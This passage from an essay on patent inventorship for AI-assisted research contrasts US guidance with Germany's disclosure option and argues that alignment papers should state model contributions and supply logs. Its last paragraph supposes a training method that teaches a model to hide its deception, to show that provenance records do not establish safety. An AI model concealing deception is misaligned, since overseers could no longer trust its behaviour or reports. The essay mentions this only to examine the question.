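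The test of conception covers only one of the five contributions to a result. Patent law gives no credit for choosing an important problem or checking the answer, though these may be the most valuable things people do when AI agents supply most of the methods.

Patent law also gives people a reason to understate what the machine did. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document human contributions and to avoid naming AI systems in application materials. This is sensible advice to a client, but following it would produce a poor provenance record. The record might include every suggestion the researcher made but not show that the agent had already proposed the same thing. Authorship rules create a similar temptation, but with patents there is money at stake as well as reputation.

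Germany's solution is better in this respect, because an applicant can name a human inventor and still state that an AI generated the invention, without endangering the patent. Alignment papers could likewise name a person who takes responsibility for the work and state plainly what the model contributed. The German patent office doesn't check the applicant's statement about the AI, so a journal that wanted a reliable statement would also have to ask for the logs.

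A patent isn't evidence that a method is safe. Burroughs Wellcome's researchers had conceived their treatment before anyone knew whether AZT worked against HIV. The Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 1987, after clinical trials that had nothing to do with who invented it. Similarly, a researcher could be the undisputed inventor of a training method that teaches a model to hide its deception, and no one could find the flaw from the records that proved who had the idea.
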